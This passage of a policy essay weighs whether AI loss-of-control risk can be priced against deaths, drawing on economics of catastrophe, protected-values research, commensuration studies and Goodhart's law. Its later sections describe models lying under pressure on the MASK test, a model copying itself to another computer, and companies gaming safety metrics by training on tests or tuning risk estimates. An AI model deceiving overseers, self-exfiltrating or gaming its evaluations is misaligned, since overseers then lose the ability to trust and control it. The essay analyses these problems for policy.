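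Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows a more basic problem, which is that the expected loss from a catastrophe can grow without limit as worse outcomes are counted. If the probability of outcomes falls faster than their severity rises, the distribution has a thin tail and the expected loss levels off. Otherwise, the distribution has a fat tail and the expected loss may never stop growing.

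In this simplified example with invented figures, the loss in well-being grows about tenfold each time consumption falls to a tenth, and halving everyone's consumption counts as a loss of 1.

| Consumption left | Loss | Chance (thin tail) | Expected loss | Chance (fat tail) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 |
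| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.010 |

With the thin tail, the total never gets much above 0.01, and an analyst can safely ignore the worst outcomes. With the fat tail, every further row adds another 0.01, so the total grows without limit. The least likely disasters then matter as much as the more likely ones, and no amount of money would be too much to spend on avoiding them.

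The tails in Weitzman's argument are fat because of ignorance. With only a short record of outcomes, we have to allow for the possibility that they vary far more than the record shows, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than the record suggests. Loss of control of AI seems to fit this description at least as well as climate change does, since there is no record of it.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), using Weitzman's name for the result. He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but held that the theorem needs special conditions that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains in a later draft that these conditions concern both the shape of the uncertainty and how much people dislike risk. A fat tail isn't enough, because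 the loss also has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a worst possible loss, the sum is finite.

Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't give a general reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis. People don't behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and the basic idea still holds: when evidence about extreme outcomes is thin, assumptions about them can determine the answer.

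The obvious remedy is to cap how bad a catastrophe can be. Weitzman's paper uses a limit that works much like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is about 0.02 if nothing counts as worse than falling to a hundredth of present consumption, and about 0.06 if the cap is at a millionth. No data can show which cap is right, since nobody has seen a civilisation lose almost everything. Analysts therefore have to judge how bad the worst outcome would be, even though the metric was meant to supply that judgement.

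Deaths have a natural cap, because a catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive. But that cap holds only for someone who leaves out future generations and gives the loss of control no weight of its own. Everyone else has to pick a figure for the cap, W.

A mistake about a cap is usually less dangerous than a mistake about a cut-off. If W is 10% too high, the company will sometimes choose the wrong plan, but mostly when the two plans are nearly equal in value. With a cut-off that is 10% too high, it may ignore a chance of catastrophe that should have overridden everything else. The cap's advantage shrinks when estimates of W differ by a factor of a million, as they do between someone who counts only deaths among the living and someone who counts 10 quadrillion future people.

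## Whether refusing to set a price only hides one

A company with separate limits on deaths and on loss of control never has to decide how many deaths one loss-of-control event counts as. An economist might answer that whoever set the limits chose a number without noticing, because both limits cost money to meet.

### The price inside two limits

Suppose a regulator allows a company's AI at most 12 expected deaths a year and at most a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of losing control. The company wants the cheapest safety measures that stay within both limits, so it chooses them to

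minimise C, subject to D ≤ 12 and P ≤ 1/20,000

where C is the yearly cost of the measures, D is the expected number of deaths and P is the chance of losing control. A sensible company buys the cheapest protection first, so each further cut in D or P costs more than the one before. The shadow price of a limit is what it would cost to tighten that limit by one unit while still meeting the other.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting deaths from 12 to 11 would cost an extra $20 million a year, and that cutting the chance of losing control by 1 in 100,000 would cost an extra $500 million. At that rate, preventing one loss-of-control event would cost 100,000 times $500 million, or $50 trillion. Dividing $50 trillion by $20 million gives 2.5 million, so the limits imply that one such event is as bad as 2.5 million deaths.

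The regulator could also relax the control limit by 1 in a million. The company would save about $50 million, which would prevent 2.5 more deaths a year. A regulator that keeps the limit gives up those 2.5 lives to avoid a 1 in a million chance of losing control. Someone who thought losing control was only as bad as 100,000 deaths would count that added risk as a tenth of a death, and would relax the limit.

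The calculation works only if both limits actually constrain the company. If its cheapest plan already has a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control, below the limit, then tightening that limit slightly costs nothing and the implied W is zero. If instead the limit on deaths doesn't constrain the company, the calculation divides by zero.

### When safeguards get cheaper

Suppose engineers find a better way to contain models, and the same cut of 1 in 100,000 costs $250 million instead of $500 million. The implied W falls to 1.25 million, although nobody's values have changed and losing control is just as bad as before. If the cost fell below about $13 million, the implied W would drop under 66,667, the break-even value for plans A and B. Anyone who used the implied W to choose between the plans would switch to plan B, which is ten times as likely to lead to a loss of control, because protecting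 control had become cheaper.

Critics take this as proof that the ratio reflects costs rather than worth. They can add that the people who set limits often don't know the costs, so the ratio may not reflect anyone's judgement.

Defenders can accept all this and still ask regulators to publish the figure. If a regulator thinks the event is as bad as 2.5 million deaths, the cheaper safeguard is a reason to tighten the control limit until the next 1 in 100,000 cut in risk costs $500 million again. A fall in the implied figure can mean the limit is out of date. If two agencies' limits imply very different values of W, the figures can also reveal the kind of uneven spending that Tengs and Graham found in American health policy. But nobody can calculate the figure for a company that doesn't state its limits, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found at least one that doesn't.

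The defenders seem right about publication, as long as the costs appear next to the ratio. But a regulator can't work out what W should be from a published ratio. That requires a figure that doesn't change with the price of safeguards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) derives one from a model in which a planner cares about everyone's well-being. Even when the risk of extinction levels off at one in a million, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast. The figure still depends on how patient the economists assume the planner to be.

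A single refusal doesn't show whether a person has a price, since someone who turns down $1 million for their vote may have a price of $2 million or no price at all. To find out which, a researcher has to change the stakes and see whether the person still refuses.

### How firmly people refuse

Psychologists have studied such refusals since the 1990s. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used that name for absolute values that people resist trading for anything else, particularly money. They suggested that these values are rules about actions rather than judgements about results. For instance, people with a protected value about forests say that nobody should buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. Philosophers call a similar kind of rule a side constraint.

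Protected values make it hard to average the answers to a public survey. If 999 people would pay $10 each to save a forest and one person says it is beyond price, the average is infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues add that infinite value may not be a coherent idea. Analysts can use the median instead, which is still $10, but it ignores how strongly the one person feels.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on how easily people give up protected values. In one, 50 students read 13 descriptions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and said whether each was never acceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They said never in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a factory dumping trash in a river. An interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would justify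 each thing they had ruled out. They could do this about half the time but changed their answer in only 10% of cases. A later version with 63 people had more effect, reducing the share of protected values from 48% to 34% among the items that people had to reconsider.

Another experiment was more like a decision about AI. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species, and the possible benefits from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pairing of harm and benefit, people rated the wheat at various probabilities, then said whether it would be acceptable if the chance of harm were low enough, or only if there were no harm at all. The table shows how often they approved the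 wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Approved, when people had no protected value | Approved, when people had a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had ruled out any harm still approved the wheat 28% of the time when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000, the same as plan A's yearly chance of losing control. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". The table only partly supports that, because in most cases people with a protected value refused even at 1 in 10 million. Each person also rated 16 combinations on one screen, which may have led them to think their answers should vary.

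Those who did approve may have treated a tiny chance as no chance. That would be a cut-off, like those philosophers have proposed for absolute rules, rather than a price. Baron and Leshner raised this possibility and ran another experiment with 52 people, varying both the probability of harm and the number of harms, from 1 to 125. People with protected values, like others, were less willing to accept larger harms. This fits a price better than a cut-off on probability, although a cut-off on expected harm would produce the same pattern.

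People's protected values also conflict with one another. When 52 people imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes they had called untouchable, they thought it wrong to cut one to save the other in only 34% of cases. In 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, but a company can't avoid the choice if every plan it has breaks some limit.

Later research casts doubt on the idea that protected values are careless. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm in order to prevent a greater harm. Some people were also more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain, so describing the same choice differently could change their answer. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found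 that people with such values preferred to act. Those who held them strongly also gave the same answers whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while people with few protected values changed theirs. This suggests that people who refuse to trade off a value can be more consistent than people who are willing to.

All of these studies involve hypothetical choices, and the experiments by Baron and Leshner had about 50 participants each, mostly students. In a recent project that repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, only about half held up. The economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar have since taken up the subject in *The Price of Our Values* (2025), a book about how people balance morals with economic realities. George DeMartino, who reviewed it in *Science*, thought it showed how having many separate moral values undermines assumptions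 economists rely on. So accepting that people make trade-offs doesn't commit anyone to a single unit.

### Anger at people who compare

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react when somebody else makes the comparison. They asked 127 students, from political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists, about ordinary purchases, such as food and housecleaning, and about "taboo trade-offs", such as paying for votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. On an index of moral outrage from 1 to 7, the taboo trades averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were angry about the taboo trades, while libertarians hardly minded them.

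In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager, Robert, who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In another version, he had to choose whether to give a single liver to Johnny or another sick boy. Some read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time.

| Robert's choice | Average outrage if he decided quickly | Average outrage if he thought for a long time |
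|---|---|---|
| Johnny, over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The money, over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Either boy, over the other | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The anger at Robert for keeping the money isn't evidence against pricing lives, because a cost-benefit analyst who values a statistical life at $10 million would also pay $1 million to save Johnny. The top row is more telling. Robert did what most people thought was right, but they were angrier with him if he had needed time to weigh a child against money. When he had to choose between two children, people were less angry if he had thought for a long time.

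This may explain why officials prefer to leave prices hidden. A regulator who spends months working out W and then picks plan A could get more blame than one who picks plan A at once. How the choice is described probably matters too. Spending $500 million to cut the chance of losing control sounds like trading money for safety. But the same sum could prevent 25 deaths at $20 million each, and choosing between two kinds of safety sounds more like choosing between the boys. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, describes people as typically resisting when asked to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars, so some of them may be rejecting the unit and not the trade.

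### What the public says about AI

Recent polls show that Americans care a great deal about keeping AI under human control, but they don't show what Americans would give up for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same about protecting workers, and about half say it about promoting innovation. Baron and Leshner warned that people can answer questions like these by calling two things very important without revealing how much of one they would exchange for the other.

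Other polls come closer to measuring a trade-off. In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in September 2026, 48% thought AI was advanced enough to pause its development outright (Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether the country should slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues (Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

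That last result could mean that voters doubt any politician can do much about extinction, or that they gave the pollster an answer they don't act on. This is at least as likely as the conclusion an economist might draw, that voters put a low price on extinction.

A July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came closest to asking about a protected value. It asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 49.5% of Americans disagreed. So at most about half consider creating AI forbidden, and fewer do if some respondents had no view. But someone who is happy for AI to exist may still refuse any trade that risks losing control of it.

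*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked more useful questions about a smaller danger. People read a scenario in which generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts, said how acceptable the risk was, and explained how they had weighed it against the benefits. They rated the risk as medium in severity (3.02 out of 5) and likely to affect many people. None of the polls above asks people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept, so a similar study of losing control of AI would need to state a probability and a benefit.

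### Whether people are right to refuse

Suppose such a study asked how many lives a year an AI system would have to save to justify a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing control, and someone answered 20. That puts W at 2 million. If W is constant, that person should require 2,000 lives for a 1 in 1,000 chance. If they instead say that no number would be enough, no single W describes their view. Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trades at low probabilities and small amounts and extrapolating to larger ones, but they note that people might not accept the extrapolation, and this person would not.

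Experiments like this could settle whether people trade at all, whether their rate stays the same, and how much the wording matters, but not whether their choices are right. A judge who takes a bribe shows that he or she will trade justice for money, not that justice is worth that much. Baron and Leshner similarly argue that people who buy products that harm endangered species may still sincerely value the species and feel guilty when they notice.

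Outrage at a trade doesn't settle whether the trade is wrong. Libertarian students hardly minded the sale of votes and Marxist students were furious, but the number of students on each side doesn't show who is right. People's considered answers deserve more weight than their first reactions, and it counts somewhat against a protected value if its holder gives it up after thinking of one good exception. But most of the students Baron and Leshner interviewed kept their protected values.

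If people choose W rather than discover it, a survey is more like a vote than a measurement, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard even if their answers are inconsistent. A regulator who learned that most of them would refuse any trade could not conclude that W is infinite, but would have a good reason not to set it quietly on their behalf.

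## How putting harms on one scale changes what is measured

Suppose a regulator publicly sets W and requires every AI company to use it when adding up risks. Companies would soon learn which changes to a model improve the total, and their staff would probably spend less time on harms that don't affect it. Sociologists who study measurement think such effects can matter as much as whether the number was right.

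*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) examines commensuration as something people do, with effects of its own, and as a way of exercising power. If officials decide that closing a newspaper counts as 40 deaths, a closure and a flood differ only in size on that scale. The figure leaves out who closed the newspaper and what its reporters were about to publish. A journalist who thinks 40 is too low has to argue about weights with the analysts who chose them and who know far more about weighting.

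Espeland and Stevens also ask what people can gain or lose by calling something incommensurable. The claim can protect people whose losses an official wants to price, but it can also suit a company that wants no limit on a harm.

### Numbers as protection for officials

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter explained why officials take up such methods. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its projects to exceed the costs. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its figures, the Corps wrote increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgement.

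Porter concluded that numbers appeal most to officials whom other people don't trust. He wrote that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An official who says "the total was 14 and the limit is 15" can defend the decision more easily than one who says "I thought it was safe enough", even if someone made up half the inputs.

If Porter is right, the demand for numerical limits on AI may come as much from distrust of AI companies as from confidence in the estimates. Distrust is still a good reason to want rules, and a formula makes it harder for an official to do favours for a friend. But officials may adopt a number because it protects them, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is accurate.

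### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

Wendy Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) is about the Orme Dam, which the US government never built. The Bureau of Reclamation wanted to put it where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, near Phoenix, to control floods and store water for the growing city. The dam would also have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a few hundred Yavapai people lived. The government offered to pay for the land, but in 1976 the residents voted 144 to 57 against selling it.

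Environmental law now required the bureau to study the effects of its plans, so it had hired economists and other social scientists. They tried to make the choice more rational by scoring the consequences of each plan and weighting the scores by how much people cared about each consequence. By Espeland's account, these analysts were sincere and wanted to include what the Yavapai would lose, which the bureau's older engineers had been more willing to ignore.

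The Yavapai objected to weighing the loss of their land against water supply and flood control. They saw the land as part of who they were, and some compared it to a mother, whom nobody would sell. In their view, weighing the loss this way misdescribed it. In September 1981 they marched for three days to the state capitol in Phoenix. Two months later the Interior Secretary, James Watt, announced that the government would pursue another plan.

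The government made the decision that the Yavapai wanted, so the case doesn't show that commensuration leads to bad decisions. Comparing the dam systematically with its alternatives probably helped, since it showed that Phoenix had other ways to control floods. But the method had no good way to record a refusal. An analyst can enter "not for sale" as a very high price, though the Yavapai never named one, or leave it out. Economists who survey people about the value of nature often discard such refusals as protest answers.

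The same thing could happen to people who would refuse any trade that risks losing control of AI. A survey to find W would either assign them an enormous W or drop them from the sample. The Yavapai put their refusal on record by voting on the sale, rather than having their preferences weighted in someone else's model.

### Law schools and their rank

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and staff to find out how the ranking had affected the schools, and published the results in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). At the time, the formula gave 40% of the weight to a school's reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% to how selective it was, 20% to whether its graduates found jobs, and 15% to its resources.

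Schools analyzed the formula to find which components they could change, a tactic Espeland later called reverse engineering. Some calculated targets for test scores and grades, then devised an admissions formula to meet them.

| What the formula counted | What some schools did |
|---|---|
| Test scores and grades of full-time students | Moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, and shifted scholarship money from poor students to high scorers |
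| Share of applicants turned away | Encouraged applications from people who had little chance |
| Share of graduates with jobs | Gave their own graduates temporary work |
| Reputation | Mailed brochures to the people who would rate them |

Some of this may have made schools better, since a dean who worries about job figures may hire more careers advisers. But a school could also rise in the ranking without teaching its students more law. Past rankings also influenced later ones, because a dean who rates well over a hundred schools knows only a few of them closely and may judge the rest partly by last year's rank.

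Espeland and Sauder attribute much of the change in law schools to commensuration itself, meaning the placing of different schools on a single scale. A school that trained working adults in the evenings, or lawyers for a poor region, used to count as a different kind of school from Yale, but the ranking made it count as a worse one. Interviews are good evidence of how this happened, though they can't show how much each school would have changed without the ranking.

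In November 2022 Yale and Harvard, two of the most prestigious schools, said they would stop cooperating with the magazine. Many others followed, and the magazine changed its formula to give more weight to jobs and less to reputation. A lower-ranked school that left alone would probably have had less effect.

An AI company working to a single total would also look for the component that is easiest to improve. Suppose W, the number of deaths that losing control counts as, is 100,000 and the total may not exceed 15. If the company puts its yearly chance of losing control at 1 in 10,000, that uses up 10 and leaves room for 5 expected deaths. If it revises the chance to 1 in 100,000, an estimate outsiders can hardly check, that uses up only 1 and leaves room for nine more expected deaths a year.

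### A fine for late parents

Putting a price on something can also change how people think about it. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract didn't mention any penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks. They then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change. The fine was 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, without explanation.

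| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents may have felt before the fine that the teacher was doing them a kindness, which they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the kindness into a service with a price, and people buy as much of a service as they find convenient. Parents went on treating it as a service after the price fell to zero.

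Alternatively, parents may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Before the fine, they didn't know how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and it might have expelled the child. This doesn't require anyone's values to have changed, and Gneezy and Rustichini write that their data can't rule out either explanation.

The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein, in remarks quoted on Econlib, used the study as an example of the appealing results that behavioural economists accept too easily. Nick Brown, in the statistics blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), doubts that the study took place exactly as described, because the number of children in each centre appears never to change. He adds that the study's researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres but lost the list of names. Readers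 replied that the paper gives one figure per centre, which could be enrolment. None of this shows that anything was wrong with the data.

Gneezy and Rustichini ran the experiment again in reply to Rubinstein, and got the managers' permission for him to phone them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short unpublished note, reports the same result in ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness rose when the fine was introduced and rose further after it ended. This time they recorded each family's lateness, and the families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most. The repeated result is reassuring, but the same researchers ran both experiments.

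Independent tests have given mixed results. According to a reader's comment on the same blog post, people in an online survey who imagined being in the parents' position expected a fine to make them late less often. That is weak evidence against the original result, since people may not know how they would behave. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants had to compensate the partner for this, and others did not.

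People who generally cared about others broke the agreement more often when they could pay for it, and selfish people broke it less often, so on average the payment made no difference. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, people who cared about others became more likely to do the work. They probably saw money for the partner as a fair exchange and money for the experimenter as a punishment.

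Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres, got the opposite result from Haifa when it began fining late parents in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell by roughly 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. They point to three differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents before it set the fine, it explained the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than by its cost, and it increased the fine with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with expulsion as a last resort.

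There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. Parents in Asnières were also late far less often to begin with, for about 0.6% of pick-ups, against nearly 5% at the Haifa centres that later got the fine. The problem looked negligible in the town's accounts, with about €9,000 of overtime in a budget of €127 million. Deschamps and Pénin think the real damage, which the overtime bill doesn't measure, was to the staff, who felt that parents didn't respect their work, and to the shared belief that parents ought to be on time.

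The Asnières fine suggests that a penalty need not become a price if it is large enough and people understand why it exists. The EU's fines for banned uses of AI resemble it in some ways, because they rise with a company's turnover and regulators can also take a system off the market. California's fine of at most $1 million per violation looks more like the one in Haifa, because a company with $500 million in revenue might find it worth paying to keep quiet about an incident.

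A published W could work in the same way. If one loss-of-control event counts as a million deaths, an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control counts as ten deaths. A company that saves eleven lives may feel that it has offset the risk, and engineers who would once have stopped to argue about the risk may no longer do so. It is unclear how closely engineers resemble parents who owe $2.70, but the possibility is a good reason not to describe a limit as an allowance.

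### One test score for loss of control

Some AI companies already use a convenient number to represent a harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared company safety frameworks in November 2025. Most thresholds were stated in words, and Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Elon Musk's company xAI did set numbers in its August 2025 framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

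MASK first uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes. It then pressures the model to say something else, perhaps with an instruction to protect a company's reputation, and checks whether the answer contradicts the belief. Honesty is relevant to control, since people can't easily supervise a system that lies to them. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met xAI's limit, and one that never lied on MASK could still copy itself to another computer. The institute found that xAI hadn't tied the limit to any scenario in which people lose control, or to any safeguard that a breach would trigger.

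Suppose a company takes a test designed to measure honesty under pressure and uses it as the limit on loss of control. The easiest way to comply is then to train the model on similar questions, which could lower the score without making the model easier to control. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure gets worse once people treat it as a target.

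The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a record of past harm, has no rating for loss of human control. As of June 2026, it had rated 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. It files 314 incidents under AI safety failures, but can rate them only by the other damage they did. Stix and colleagues similarly left disempowerment out of their loss-of-control scale.

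In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) use a large language model to read incident reports and rate the severity of direct, indirect and inferred damage for each kind of harm, which gives thirty ratings per incident. They argue that a one-dimensional score can't represent these ratings without losing information. They extend the Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality, to cover the three sorts of damage together. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms come out highest.

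A high score means that severity is unevenly spread across the incidents, much as a high income Gini means that a few people have most of the money. It doesn't mean that the harm is worse. Giudici and colleagues say only that the high-scoring categories may deserve a closer look, but a hurried official could easily mistake the ranking for a list of the worst harms.

An earlier paper, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), used only the order of severity ratings because exact scores are often arbitrary. It cites evidence that curators of another incident database often rate the same incident differently. This approach avoids false precision but, like the warning levels for loss of control, leaves out how far apart the steps are.

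### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

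Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)) ^ (1/n)

Suppose a model gave the two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the square root of 16 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

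Perplexity is attractive as a single metric because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute it, and because models that predict text better have generally been more capable in other ways too. But it measures capability and leaves out harms such as deaths, loss of control and damage to elections. Two models with the same perplexity could differ enormously in how dangerous they are, for example because one refuses to help with weapons or because the owner of one lets it run without supervision. A limit on perplexity therefore limits ability, and doesn't help anyone decide how bad one harm is compared with another.

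Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could keep improving its model in ways the measure doesn't capture. It could also stay under the limit by making the model worse at predicting text that doesn't matter to its customers.

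Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in the objection, but the mechanism is plausible. Law schools used the same tactic. The formula gives credit for some things and not others, and the people subject to it put their effort into what earns credit.

### What outsiders can do with a number

The critics of measurement rely on numbers too. The Future of Life Institute could object to xAI's limit because xAI had written it down. A company that promised only to "take loss of control seriously" would have given the institute much less to criticise. Someone had counted the black newborns who went without a cheap test for sickle cell disease, so Tengs and Graham could point out that they made up a fifth of all black newborns. Heinzerling could then attack Tengs and Graham's figures because they had published them. And Deschamps and Pénin know from the town's records of late pick-ups that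 the fine in Asnières worked.

Before law schools were ranked, applicants relied on reputation and gossip, which favoured schools that were already famous and people who knew lawyers. Even a bad metric can be fairer than none if the alternative is insiders' private judgement. AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, so outsiders have a lot to gain from figures they can check.

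Not all the problems in this section come from using a single scale. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a poor threshold even though it covered only one kind of harm. Companies can train models to pass any fixed test, whether it feeds into a total or stands alone. Separate limits would stop a more optimistic estimate of the risk of losing control from allowing nine more deaths, but a company could still skew the estimate it uses for the control limit.

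Regulators can make gaming harder by changing the tests often, letting people outside the company choose them, and keeping some questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. But tests hidden from the company are usually hidden from the public too. Critics could then learn that a model scored 49% but not whether the questions had anything to do with losing control. Outside evaluators could look at the questions, but people would then have to trust the evaluators, and Porter's engineers turned to numbers because people didn't trust them.
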